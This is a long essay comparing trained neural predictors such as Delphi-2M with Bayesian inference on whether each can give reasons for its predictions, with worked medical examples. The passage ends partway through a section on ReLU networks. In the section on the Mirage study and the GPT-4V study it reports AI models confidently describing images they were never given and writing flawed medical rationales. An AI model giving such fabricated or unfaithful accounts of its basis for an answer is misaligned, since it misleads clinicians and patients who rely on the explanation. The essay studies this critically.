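# Whether a trained predictor can give reasons for its outputs, compared with probabilistic inference

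## The claim, and what a reason for a prediction would be

A computer program can make a prediction by explicit probabilistic inference. People write down the hypotheses, give each a starting probability, and compute how much the evidence should raise or lower it. The program can instead be a trained predictor, which is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters a training procedure has adjusted until its outputs match those in a set of examples. Nobody writes down hypotheses for a trained predictor, and critics have argued for years that it therefore gives answers without reasons. This criticism matters most when someone, such as a doctor, must act on the answer.

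Delphi-2M is a trained predictor of disease. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) made it by adapting GPT-2, an early language model, to process lists of dated diagnoses instead of text. They trained it on the records of 402,799 people in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. Given one person's history, the model returns a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. For one participant, aged 68, the estimated risk of pancreatic cancer had risen 19-fold just before doctors diagnosed it. Pancreatic cancer is rare, so a 19-fold rise does not amount to a prediction that this person has it, but the estimate moved strongly in the right direction, and a doctor looking at it would want to know why.

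Shmatko and colleagues answered this with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each entry in the record contributed to the output by comparing outputs across many partial versions of the record. They traced the increase to a series of earlier digestive tract diagnoses. Whether that counts as a reason depends on what the doctor was asking and on what kind of calculation produced the number from the record.

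### The two calculations

A neural network works on lists of numbers, so the record must first be converted into one. The numbers then pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The usual rule, ReLU, changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, called the unit's activation, passes to the next layer. Delphi-2M also has machinery for relating one entry in the record to another, but there too the weights are the same for every patient once training is over, while the activations differ from patient to patient. The model has about 2.2 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot.

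Training sets the weights to reduce the loss, a score that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For Delphi-2M, the right answer is the next diagnosis in the person's record and when it came, and training includes no explanation of what an organ such as the pancreas is.

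Probabilistic inference starts from a hypothesis in words, say that this patient has pancreatic cancer. The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in, follows from Bayes's rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E) is the probability of seeing that evidence whether or not H is true. In an invented example, one person in 1,000 has the cancer, and a certain digestive complaint occurs in 40 percent of people who have it and 2 percent of people who don't. Then P(E) is 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999, or about 0.0204, and the posterior for a patient with the complaint is 0.0004 / 0.0204, or just under 2 percent. That is nearly twenty times the prior, but the patient still has about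 a 98 percent chance of not having the cancer.

A doctor who doubts the 2 percent can identify the input she thinks is wrong, for example how common the complaint is among healthy people, and recalculate with a better figure. She can't do the same with Delphi-2M, because none of its weights is labelled as such a quantity. Its weights and activations may still jointly function as a prior or a likelihood, but a description of the training procedure is not enough to determine whether they do.

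### The claim in its 2026 form

*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, 2026) turns this contrast into a claim about rationality. It follows probability from Pascal and Fermat's 1654 letters to Albert Tarantola's work on inferring the Earth's interior from seismic recordings. Tarantola held that the full answer to such a problem is the posterior over all candidate models, and that choosing a single best model discards information. The paper places neural networks at the end of this history and treats them as a powerful detour from it.

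The paper's argument begins with the geometry of ReLU networks, which divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions and apply one linear formula in each. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes, but this does not explain why the function has the values it has. The loss is a single number that does not separate uncertainty about a fact, noise in a measurement and vagueness in a concept. Even a network with a memory only carries an internal state forward and computes the next output from it, which the paper does not count as checking whether a hypothesis is still plausible. The paper concludes that a network approximates a mapping and does not revise hypotheses, so it can "produce a prediction without representing why that prediction holds". It also presents a simulation in which a network tracks an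 oscillator well until the force driving the oscillator changes.

The paper limits its claim to present architectures in their standard use as scientific predictors, and leaves open whether an artificial system could ever understand anything. It also accepts that networks embody geometric and statistical assumptions, but objects that nobody can read these off as hypotheses, priors or likelihoods. The appendices are less careful, and state without qualification that a network infers no probability and has no hypotheses at all.

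Anyone can see that a standard network does not display its hypotheses, which is the hedged claim. The bare claim, that it contains nothing that works like a hypothesis, has to be tested by examining the insides of trained networks. The flat-sided geometry cannot establish it, because the mapping from evidence to posterior is itself a function, often a continuous one, and the approximation theorem that Le Mouël and colleagues cite applies to that function as much as to any other. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. It leaves open whether training finds them and whether a network that matched the posterior would contain anything like separate hypotheses.

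Similar complaints predate the 2026 statement. In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, described a network in The Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning* as a chain of simple geometric transformations, and compared it to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper one movement at a time. He concluded that deep learning could not produce software from a product manager's description, however much data it had. Language models now do this routinely. He drew a wrong forecast from a correct geometric description, which is a good reason to be wary of inferring limits on a network's ability directly from its geometry.

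Judea Pearl's version is the better known. Pearl developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s so that machines could reason from symptoms to probable diseases. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he dismissed the achievements of deep learning as "curve fitting". Pearl (2018) made the scholarly case in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arguing that a system that learns in a purely statistical mode cannot reason about interventions (what if we ban cigarettes?) or about what would have happened had the past gone differently. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) contrasted "data fitting" with "data interpreting" and compared them on transparency, explainability and convenience.

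Pearl instead separates association from causation. By that standard, a probabilistic calculation that infers malaria from a fever and a trip to Africa does not achieve much either. In the Quanta Magazine interview, he called his own tools for prediction and diagnosis merely the tip of human intelligence. A probabilistic model can specify every hypothesis and likelihood without determining what would happen if somebody intervened, so whether a predictor has reasons for its outputs is a separate question from whether it represents causes.

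### What "why?" can ask for

The doctor who asks why the cancer risk came out so high may want a supporting reason, meaning a fact that makes the output more likely to be true. The digestive diagnoses qualify if people who have them go on to develop pancreatic cancer more often than other people do, even if the diagnoses don't cause the cancer. A falling barometer is likewise an excellent reason to expect a storm, although the coming storm causes the fall. Shmatko and colleagues warn against reading their model's dependencies as causes that anyone could use to change a patient's future health, but that warning doesn't weaken the diagnoses as evidence.

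She may instead want the operative reason, which is what the system actually relied on to produce the output. Or she may want a stated reason, which is whatever the system, or someone speaking for it, offers as the basis of the output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a related distinction that philosophers of action draw between reasons that favour an action and reasons for which someone acts.

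In the published case, all three seem to coincide. The digestive diagnoses plausibly support the prediction, SHAP identifies them as what moved it, and the researchers offer them as the explanation. But small changes to the case would make the three differ.

Suppose two of the patient's close relatives had died of pancreatic cancer. Their deaths would support the prediction, but they would have played no part in the output, and nobody would have offered them as its basis, because Delphi-2M takes in only diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. The model also leaves out blood tests, even though a single blood marker, HbA1c, predicts diabetes better than Delphi-2M does.

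Now suppose the estimate rose merely because the patient's record contained hospital entries. UK Biobank assembled its data from general practitioners, hospitals, registries and participants' own reports, but not every source was available for every person. People without hospital data are therefore missing a whole set of diagnoses, and the model learned this pattern. Hospitals make 93 percent of septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital data as for people with none. Shmatko and colleagues allow that some of this difference may be medically sound, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but they judge that some of the associations are artefacts of incomplete data. To that extent, the hospital entries help predict what the database will contain but are little evidence of what will happen in the patient's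 body, so no doctor would offer them as the reason for the estimate.

A stated reason can also be unconnected to how the prediction was computed. Delphi-2M outputs rates rather than text, but its developers suggest that a medical language model could get its numbers from a model like theirs. The language model would then be explaining a risk that another model had computed, and its explanation could describe a mass on a scan even if the patient had never been scanned.

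In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60 percent of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses based on missing X-rays, heart tracings and skin photographs, its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanomas that would need urgent action. They also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the pictures removed. It beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average on questions held back from training, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model had no X-rays, so its correct answers did not depend on the X-ray findings in its explanations. They presumably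 depended on cues in the wording and regularities in how the benchmark's makers wrote it.

### Four tests

Any account of a prediction, whoever gives it, can face the same four questions.

1. Does the account bear on whether the output is true?
2. Is it what moved the output?
3. Does the output change when the reason is defeated?
4. Can the person who receives the account check it?

The deaths in the family bear on whether the prediction is true but did not affect the output, while nearly the reverse holds for the hospital entries. Finding out what affected an output requires an intervention, which means changing an input or a value inside the model and observing what happens to the output. Asadi and colleagues did this in the crudest way, by removing the image, and four models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy across six benchmarks. This figure somewhat overstates how well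 the models do without images, because guessing among a few listed answers is sometimes correct by chance. It also does not show that a model ignores an image when it has one. It does show that a correct answer and a fluent description of a lung are weak evidence that the image of the lung influenced the output.

A stricter demand is that a reason be open to defeat, which happens when new information takes away the support the reason gave. If the patient in the invented example turns out to have gallstones, which cause the digestive complaint in 40 percent of people whether or not they have the cancer, the two likelihoods become equal. The posterior then falls back to the prior of 1 in 1,000, if gallstones have no bearing of their own on the cancer. With Delphi-2M, the doctor can delete the digestive diagnoses from the record and run the model again. The estimate should drop if SHAP is right,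 but that shows only that the model relied on those diagnoses. It is harder to enter the fact that they no longer count, because the model's vocabulary consists of diagnoses, a few personal details and death, with no entry for a diagnosis that has since been explained away. The doctor could enter the gallstones, which have their own code, but they are another digestive diagnosis, and only an experiment can show whether the estimate would then fall, as it should on these numbers, or rise further.

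Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (2022) that a person who makes a decision based on a system's recommendation can be responsible for it only if an explanation of the recommendation is available to her. In the pancreatic cancer case, the doctor could check that the diagnoses are in the record and look up how often they precede the cancer, but she would need access to the model to confirm that they affected its output.

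SleepFM would give her less to go on. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained it on more than 585,000 hours of overnight recordings. From one night's sleep, it predicts 130 conditions with a concordance index of at least 0.75, which means that in at least three out of four pairs of patients, the one it ranks at higher risk falls ill first. The researchers showed that brain signals count for more in neurological and mental disorders, and heart signals in circulatory ones. They call interpretation for a single patient "inherently challenging" and leave it to further work. Their co-author James Zou told Bai (2026), in *New AI model predicts disease risk while you sleep*, "It doesn't explain that to us in English."

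Writing the reasons in English would not be enough either. The 2024 study *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* found that an older OpenAI model matched or beat the human physician in eight of nine specialties on questions about medical images, but eight of the nine physicians found hidden flaws in its written rationales. The better a physician did on the questions, the larger the share of flaws that physician tended to find (rank correlation of about 0.92). Nine physicians is a very small sample, but if the pattern holds, doctors who are less able to reach a diagnosis alone are also less likely to notice a bad explanation of it.

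## How probabilistic inference accounts for its conclusions, and where the account stops

A written rationale can sound right and have nothing to do with how the answer came about. In a probabilistic calculation, a person can read the very steps that produce the number, and rewriting Bayes's rule in terms of odds makes each step easier to see. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99. In this form, the rule is:

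posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The P(E) from the earlier version has cancelled out.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose 1 percent of a clinic's patients have a disease. A positive test is 10 times as common among patients with the disease as among patients without it, and a certain symptom is 4 times as common. The odds that a patient with a positive test and the symptom has the disease are 1/99 × 10 × 4, or 40 to 99, which is a probability of 40/139, or 28.8 percent.

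Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (Yuan, Lim and Lu, 2014) traces it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950 and, independently, to Minsky and Selfridge in 1961. With base-10 logarithms, the example is as follows.

| Item | Multiplies the odds by | Adds to the log odds | Probability so far |
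|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | (starts at 1/99) | −1.996 | 1.0% |
| Positive test | 10 | +1.000 | 9.2% |
| Symptom | 4 | +0.602 | 28.8% |
| Total | 40/99 | −0.394 | 28.8% |

The table already explains the 28.8 percent. Both findings favour the disease, and the test counts for more than the symptom, but together they don't quite make up for how rare the disease is. On a scale by Harold Jeffreys that Yuan and colleagues reproduce, a ratio between 30 and 100 is very strong evidence, so the patient has very strong evidence for the disease even though she probably doesn't have it.

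In percentage points, the contribution of each finding depends on which comes first. If the test comes first, it adds about 8 points and the symptom then adds nearly 20. If the symptom comes first, it adds about 3 points and the test then adds 25. The weights are 1.000 for the test and 0.602 for the symptom in either order.

Xu and Smets (2013) point out in *Generating Explanations for Evidential Reasoning* that this works only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. Here, that means that among patients with the disease, those who test positive and those who test negative must be equally likely to have the symptom. The same must hold among patients without the disease.

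Real findings often break this condition. Suppose the test and the symptom both respond to the same inflammation, so among patients who have tested positive, the symptom is only 1.5 times as common in those with the disease as in those without it. The two findings together multiply the odds by 15 instead of 40, and the posterior is about 13 percent. The symptom's weight is 0.176 if it is counted after the test. If the symptom is counted first, its weight is 0.602 and the test's weight falls to 0.574. The total is the same either way, and the probabilities give no basis for choosing one division over the other. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) notes the same problem in an earlier explanation method built on weights of evidence, whose results depend on the order in which the user enters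 the findings.

### When one reason cancels another

Contributions can differ more than this. Suppose that on a given morning it has rained with probability 0.2 and a sprinkler has run with probability 0.1, and that the two are independent. Either one always wets the grass, and nothing else does. This is a small Bayesian network, which is a graph of named variables, each with a table giving its probability for every state of the variables that feed into it. Here, rain and sprinkler both feed into wet grass.

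The grass stays dry only if there is no rain and the sprinkler doesn't run, so the probability that it is wet is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. Rain always wets the grass, so the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. If somebody then reports that the sprinkler ran, the probability of rain returns to 0.2. The sprinkler would have wet the grass with or without rain, so the wet grass is no longer evidence of rain. This is called explaining away. If we knew nothing about the grass, the report would not change the probability of rain.

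In base-10 logarithms, the wet grass adds 1 to the log odds of rain and the sprinkler then subtracts 1. In the other order, the sprinkler and the wet grass each add 0. The sprinkler therefore counts heavily against rain or not at all, depending on what else is already known, so an explanation of its effect has to include that information.

This example also shows how new information can defeat a reason. Once we learn that the sprinkler has run, wet grass stops counting as evidence of rain. This follows from the tables, so nobody had to write a separate rule for it. The same happened in the cancer example, when gallstones accounted for the digestive complaint.

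### Getting an explanation out of a larger network

Explicit steps are of limited use until someone selects the ones that matter. Anyone can follow a calculation with three variables by hand, but ALARM, a standard test network for patient monitoring, has 37 variables and 509 parameters, and a full record of its calculations would not help a busy doctor. The medical program MYCIN, which used explicit rules, did at least as well as specialists at diagnosis, but physicians were reluctant to use it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to its inability to explain its advice clearly.

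What an explanation should include depends on the question. In a 2002 review that both Kyrimi and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues draw on, Lacave and Díez divided explanations of Bayesian networks by what they explain. Explaining the model means showing what it contains, such as a 5 percent chance of tuberculosis for travellers to certain countries and 1 percent for everyone else. Explaining the reasoning means showing how the findings led to the posterior, or why they did not lead to the result the user expected. Explaining the evidence means working out which unobserved facts would account for the findings. A doctor who asks why the estimated risk went up wants the reasoning explained, but one who asks why the patient is ill wants the evidence explained.

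#### Explaining the evidence

Choosing the best explanation of the evidence is surprisingly hard. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with an electric circuit that has four gates, A, B, C and D, each of which lets current through only if it is defective. Current can pass through A alone, or through B and then either C or D. The prior probabilities of a defect are 0.016 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.1 for D. Current flows through the circuit, and an engineer wants to know why.

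The most probable single fact is that D is in good order (probability 0.699), which doesn't explain the current. The most probable full description of all four gates is that B and C are defective and A and D are fine. This includes the real explanation but adds two facts that have little to do with the current. Choosing the description that makes the current most probable is worse still, because in that description all four gates are defective.

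Yuan and colleagues propose a method called most relevant explanation, in which an explanation can mention any subset of the gates. The method ranks candidates by how much the evidence multiplies their odds. "B and C are defective" ranks first, with a factor of 42.62. Excluding longer variants of that explanation, "A is defective" ranks second, with 39.44. Adding "A is not defective" to the first explanation lowers its factor to 42.15, so the method leaves that detail out. The method also captures explaining away, since the factor for a defect in A falls from 39.44 to 1.03 once B and C are known to be defective.

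The score measures how much the evidence raised the probability of a hypothesis, which is different from how probable the hypothesis now is. The figures imply a posterior of about 39 percent that B and C are both defective. The posterior that B is defective, whatever the state of C, is 65 percent, and it can never be lower than the posterior for both. An engineer deciding which gate to inspect first should therefore use the posteriors, even though the method better explains why current is flowing.

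#### Explaining the reasoning

Kyrimi and colleagues wanted to explain a network that estimates, within ten minutes of a trauma patient's arrival at hospital, the risk that the patient's blood will not clot properly. Their software removes each finding in turn and recalculates the risk to measure how far it moves, then lists the findings that raised the risk and those that lowered it. In one example, the risk was 11 percent, 14 percent higher than for an average trauma patient. The findings that raised it included blood in the chest and a high-energy injury, and those that lowered it included normal lactate and no long bone fracture. Further levels of the explanation show which unobserved variables the evidence passed through, such as how much oxygen was reaching the tissues.

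Removing one finding at a time can miss reasons when either would be enough without the other. Suppose we know that it rained and that the sprinkler ran, and we want to explain why the grass is sure to be wet. Removing either fact leaves the grass just as sure to be wet, so both score zero. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge and accept this weakness, because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of findings and emergency doctors can't wait. They also lower the threshold for a "significant" finding until at least half of the findings pass, so a finding's place on the list depends partly on how weak the others are.

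*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) instead traces the routes that evidence takes through a network. Its main example is ASIA, a small 1988 network about lung disease. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both feed into a variable called "tuberculosis or cancer", which is true if the patient has at least one of them. That variable affects the X-ray result. A user enters an abnormal X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis, and asks about lung cancer.

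A factor argument is a route, or several joined routes, from the findings to the variable in question. Here it has two steps:

1. The X-ray is abnormal, so "tuberculosis or cancer" becomes much more probable.
2. "Tuberculosis or cancer" is probably true and the patient does not have tuberculosis, so lung cancer becomes much more probable.

To measure a step, the software multiplies the table that connects the variables by the evidence that has arrived so far, then sums over every variable in the table except the one the step leads to. It divides the result by what the same table would give without any evidence, so that only the change remains. For this argument, Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, calculates 0.9515 for cancer and 0.0485 for no cancer. The strength of the argument is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 2.98, which means the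 argument multiplies the odds of cancer by about 20.

To determine whether to present two arguments separately, the software also multiplies their individual effects on the odds and compares the product with their combined effect. If the two are close, it presents the arguments separately. Suppose C is true exactly when A and B are both true, and A and B are independent, each with a probability of one half. Learning that A is true triples the odds of C, and so does learning that B is true. Multiplying the two effects would raise the probability of C from 25 to 75 percent, but C is certain once both are known. The software therefore presents A and B as one argument, which avoids some of the problems with contributions that do not add up.

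Sevilla and colleagues admit that their measure of a step is "purely heuristic" and has no clear meaning in probability theory. They tested it on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables by estimating posteriors from the arguments and comparing them with those from a standard inference algorithm. The average gap ranged from 7 to 14 percentage points across the networks. The two methods ranked the posteriors almost identically (rank correlation of at least 0.92), but the arguments tended to overstate the strength of the evidence.

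The earlier test by Sevilla also measured how large the error would be if one ignored the evidence and kept the prior. On ASIA, the average error was 7.8 percentage points with the arguments and 17.2 without them, but in one query out of twenty the arguments were wrong by about 28 points or more. On ALARM, the arguments also did much better in percentage points, but in log odds, which are more sensitive to errors near 0 and 100 percent, they did hardly any better than ignoring the evidence (2.01 against 2.06).

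The verbal explanation is therefore only roughly faithful to what the system relied on. Anyone can check the underlying calculation, but the user reads a summary of a somewhat different one.

Turning the numbers into words loses more information. The templates use "strongly" for any change in log odds between 1 and 10. With natural logarithms, that covers multiplying the odds by anything from about 2.7 to about 22,000. The sentences also describe the change without giving the prior. Multiplying the odds by 20 raises a prior of 50 percent to about 95 percent, but raises one of 1 percent only to about 17 percent. The shortest template reads "we infer that" lung cancer is present, without mentioning the prior.

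#### Whether the explanations help

Sevilla and colleagues tested their explanations on 25 people from their professional network, who worked in computer science and engineering. Only two had much experience with Bayesian networks, and seven had never heard of them. Each person saw two of three scenarios based on ASIA. For each scenario, they read a baseline that only stated how the probability changed, an explanation generated by the method of Kyrimi and colleagues, and one made of factor arguments. They did not know which method the researchers had invented. The researchers discarded the answers of four people who misunderstood the task or rushed through it.

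| | Baseline | Kyrimi and colleagues | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped me understand the change (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Chosen as most helpful (41 votes) | 9 | 5 | 27 |

Factor arguments were not clearly easier to follow than the baseline, since the difference in the first row could well be chance, but participants felt they understood more. When asked about combining methods, participants favoured factor arguments together with the baseline in 19 of 36 answers. This makes sense because the baseline supplies the probabilities that the arguments omit. Some participants complained of too much detail.

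The study measured whether people felt they understood. They did not have to find a mistake in the network or predict what it would do with a new patient. The study also included no doctors as such, and the network's makers had designed it for demonstration.

Kyrimi and colleagues gave 16 clinicians 10 trauma cases. Half of the cases came with only the network's prediction, and the other half also came with an explanation. In 71 percent of responses, the explanation contained at least half of the findings that the clinician had independently named as important. But the explanations did not significantly increase trust (p = 0.82), and they did not change what the clinicians said they would do next. For patients who had the clotting disorder, clinicians who read the explanation rated the risk somewhat higher than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048).

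The null result on trust is weak evidence against explanations, because the clinicians were experienced, the sample was small, and standard treatment would have been much the same either way. More seriously, the researchers used only cases the network got right. A good explanation should raise trust when the network is right and lower it when the network is wrong, and the researchers could test only the first effect.

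### What the calculation takes as given

Even a perfect explanation of the reasoning would start from the prior and the likelihoods, which Bayes's rule cannot justify. In the clinic example, a specialist who knows that 5 percent of her patients have the disease would calculate a 68 percent probability of disease from the same two findings, while a general practitioner whose patients have it at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would calculate less than 4 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, since each multiplied the prior odds by 40.

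They can settle the matter by counting patients, but a count supports a probability for the next patient only if we assume that the next patient resembles those already counted. We can defend that assumption with more data and further assumptions, but the defence eventually rests on something that no calculation in the chain has supported. All reasoning from experience has this limit, so it is hardly an objection to probability in particular. The reasons a probabilistic model gives for its conclusion therefore depend on its premises being true.

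Some premises are hard to notice because they concern what the model leaves out. Yuan and colleagues assume that the network contains everything the explainer knows. The sprinkler network has no variable for a neighbour who empties a bucket on the lawn. If the grass is wet after a night with no rain and no sprinkler, this evidence has probability zero in the model, and Bayes's rule requires dividing by zero. Delphi-2M had a similar gap, because there was no way to enter the fact that a diagnosis no longer counted. The gap in the sprinkler network is easier to fill, because a modeller can add a variable for buckets, extend one table and leave the rest unchanged. But she has to think of buckets first, and a model whose hypotheses are all false still divides all of its probability among them.

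The explanation also depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Yuan and colleagues discuss an example by Shimony about a Mr Smith, who is healthy with probability 0.8. If he is healthy he usually goes hiking, and if he is ill he usually stays at home. Given that he survives his vacation, the program looks for the most probable combination of health and location. If "hiking" is a single option, the answer is that he was healthy and went hiking. If the modeller lists 100 equally attractive trails separately, each trail gets a hundredth of the probability of hiking, and the answer changes to ill and at home. The posterior probability that he is healthy is the same in both versions, so the fault is in how the method picks an explanation, not in Bayes's rule. A user who saw only the explanation could not tell that it depended on how the modeller had listed the trails.

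### Approximate answers

Large networks also raise a practical problem. A complete table of probabilities for 37 variables with two states each would have about 137 billion entries. A Bayesian network avoids this table by recording only which variables directly affect which, so ALARM needs just 509 parameters. But answering a query may still require summing over a huge number of combinations. Exact inference in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can avoid exponentially long calculations in the worst case. The running time depends less on the number of variables than on how they are connected, which computer scientists measure by treewidth. Treewidth is low for graphs that branch like a tree and high for densely connected ones.

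Programs often compute approximate answers. Sevilla and colleagues use message passing, an algorithm in which each variable repeatedly sends its neighbours a summary of the evidence it has received from elsewhere. If there is only one route between any two variables, the summaries converge to the exact posterior. If there are loops, evidence can travel around a loop and be counted again as if it were new. The answer is then approximate, and the algorithm may never converge.

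When this happens, the tables no longer fully account for the output. Part of it comes from the approximation, and counting a finding twice is not a reason to believe the result. Unlike a neural network, a probabilistic network still defines an exact posterior, so there is a correct answer to compare the output with. On small networks, researchers can compute that posterior and measure the error. On large ones, they often can't, and have to trust the approximation for other reasons, such as its success on smaller problems.

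Explanations have similar limits. The number of routes between two variables can grow factorially with the size of the network, and the number of ways to combine them grows exponentially with the number of routes. Sevilla and colleagues recommend their method, without further optimisation, for networks of about 20 variables and a treewidth of 2. Many medical networks are bigger, and a language model has billions of parameters. Nobody has shown that a Bayesian network anywhere near that size would be as readable as a small one.

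### Whether the labels do the work

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that the small networks are as readable as they look. His 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that a sprinkler network much like the one above is readable mostly because of its variable names. The mathematics does not use these names, so replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings leaves every posterior unchanged. The same graph could just as well describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

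Wentworth accepts that a causal model was never meant to connect its symbols to the world, but he thinks interpretability is about exactly that connection. Researchers studying a neural network look for a unit that responds to trees, then check that it really represents trees. A variable labelled "tree" in a probabilistic model needs the same check, and Wentworth holds that nobody is any better at doing it there. He even suggests that an unlabelled neural network has an advantage, because it makes it obvious that people don't know what its parts represent.

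A commenter on the essay replied that interpretability depends on size. A probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. On this view, Wentworth is right about the giant probabilistic models that someone might one day learn from data, but wrong about the ones people use now. The medical examples fit this reply, since ALARM has 509 parameters, which a person could go through one at a time, and Delphi-2M has about 2.2 million.

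Another reply is that a Bayesian network comes with a known algorithm. Even if the labels are random strings, anyone can see that the program multiplies probabilities from tables and sums over the unknowns. If researchers opened up a neural network and found it performing Bayesian inference on a large network of unlabelled variables, that would be a major discovery. With a Bayesian network, they know this from the start. A neural network's operations are also fully known, but they are the same whatever the network computes. A user who knows that a program performs Bayesian inference can predict more about its behaviour, for example that it will lower the probability of rain when the sprinkler turns out to have run.

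Wentworth's argument is stronger for some variables than for others. In the trauma network, "lactate" means lactate because a person enters a laboratory result there. The arithmetic does not use the label, but the people who supply the numbers do, and the predictions would suffer if they misapplied it. Delphi-2M's inputs and outputs are also named after real diagnoses, so labels on inputs and outputs do little to distinguish the two kinds of system. The important difference is in the variables between inputs and outputs. The trauma network has one called "perfusion", which the doctor does not observe, while Delphi-2M has unnamed activations. If experts used their knowledge of blood flow to choose the tables around "perfusion", there is good reason to trust the name. If an algorithm adjusted those tables to improve predictions, the variable may have come to represent something else, and the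 name would then mislead in the way Wentworth describes.

A label doesn't prove what a variable represents, but a critic can use it to decide what to check. A doctor told that poor perfusion raised the risk can examine the patient's circulation, but she could do nothing if told only that variable 23 had a high value.

### Propositions with blurred edges

Labels cause a further difficulty when their words are vague. Le Mouël and colleagues, who criticise neural networks for lacking hypotheses, argue that probability is also limited, because it applies to propositions that are either true or false. Mathematically, an event is a set of outcomes, and every outcome is either in the set or outside it. But scientists routinely call a signal weak, an anomaly significant or a model acceptable, and none of these terms has a sharp boundary. A full posterior over models of the Earth's interior does not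 determine which models are acceptable.

One clinician in the study by Kyrimi and colleagues read that a lactate of 4.5 did not support the prediction and asked whether 4.6 would have. A network with discrete variables needs cut-offs to sort measurements into categories, and patients on either side of a cut-off can be almost identical. An explanation that reports only the category makes a tiny difference between patients look like a difference in the reasons for their predictions.

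Probability theory has some ways around this. A modeller can keep lactate as a continuous quantity, as the method of Kyrimi and colleagues allows, so that the risk changes smoothly without a cut-off. She can also replace a vague proposition with a more precise one about how people use the word. "This X-ray is abnormal" may have no definite truth value in a borderline case, but "most radiologists would call this X-ray abnormal" usually does, so it can have a probability. That is often enough for a prediction. It does not settle whether the borderline X-ray really is abnormal, and answering that question with a probability of 0.5 would misleadingly imply that there is a hidden fact to discover.

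Le Mouël and colleagues turn to fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. It assigns an object a degree of membership in a category, from 0 to 1, so an X-ray can be abnormal to degree 0.6 even when nobody is uncertain about the picture. Somebody still has to choose the function that assigns these degrees, and that choice is a premise, just as a prior is. Vagueness does not favour trained predictors either. Delphi-2M learns from diagnosis codes that a doctor either entered or did not, so the people who filled in the records drew the sharp boundaries before training began.

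## How a trained network arrives at a prediction

An account of how a network such as Delphi-2M makes predictions has to begin with the arithmetic it performs, because it has no tables of priors and likelihoods. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a network built only from ReLU units, and two units are enough to show how it works.

### One formula for each region

The network has a single input, x. One unit computes max(0, x) and the other computes max(0, x − 1). The output is the first minus twice the second:

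f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

If x is below 0, both units give zero, and so does the network. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, and the output is x. Above 1, both are active, and the output is x − 2(x − 1), or 2 − x. The graph is flat until x = 0, rises to a peak of 1 at x = 1, and then keeps falling.

| x | First unit | Second unit | Formula in this region | Slope | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
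| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | x | +1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 − x | −1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 − x | −1 | −8 |

A region is a set of inputs that activate the same units. A network with n units can have at most 2^n regions, because each unit is either active or inactive (*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, 2020). Two units would allow four regions, but this network has only three because no number is both above 1 and below 0.

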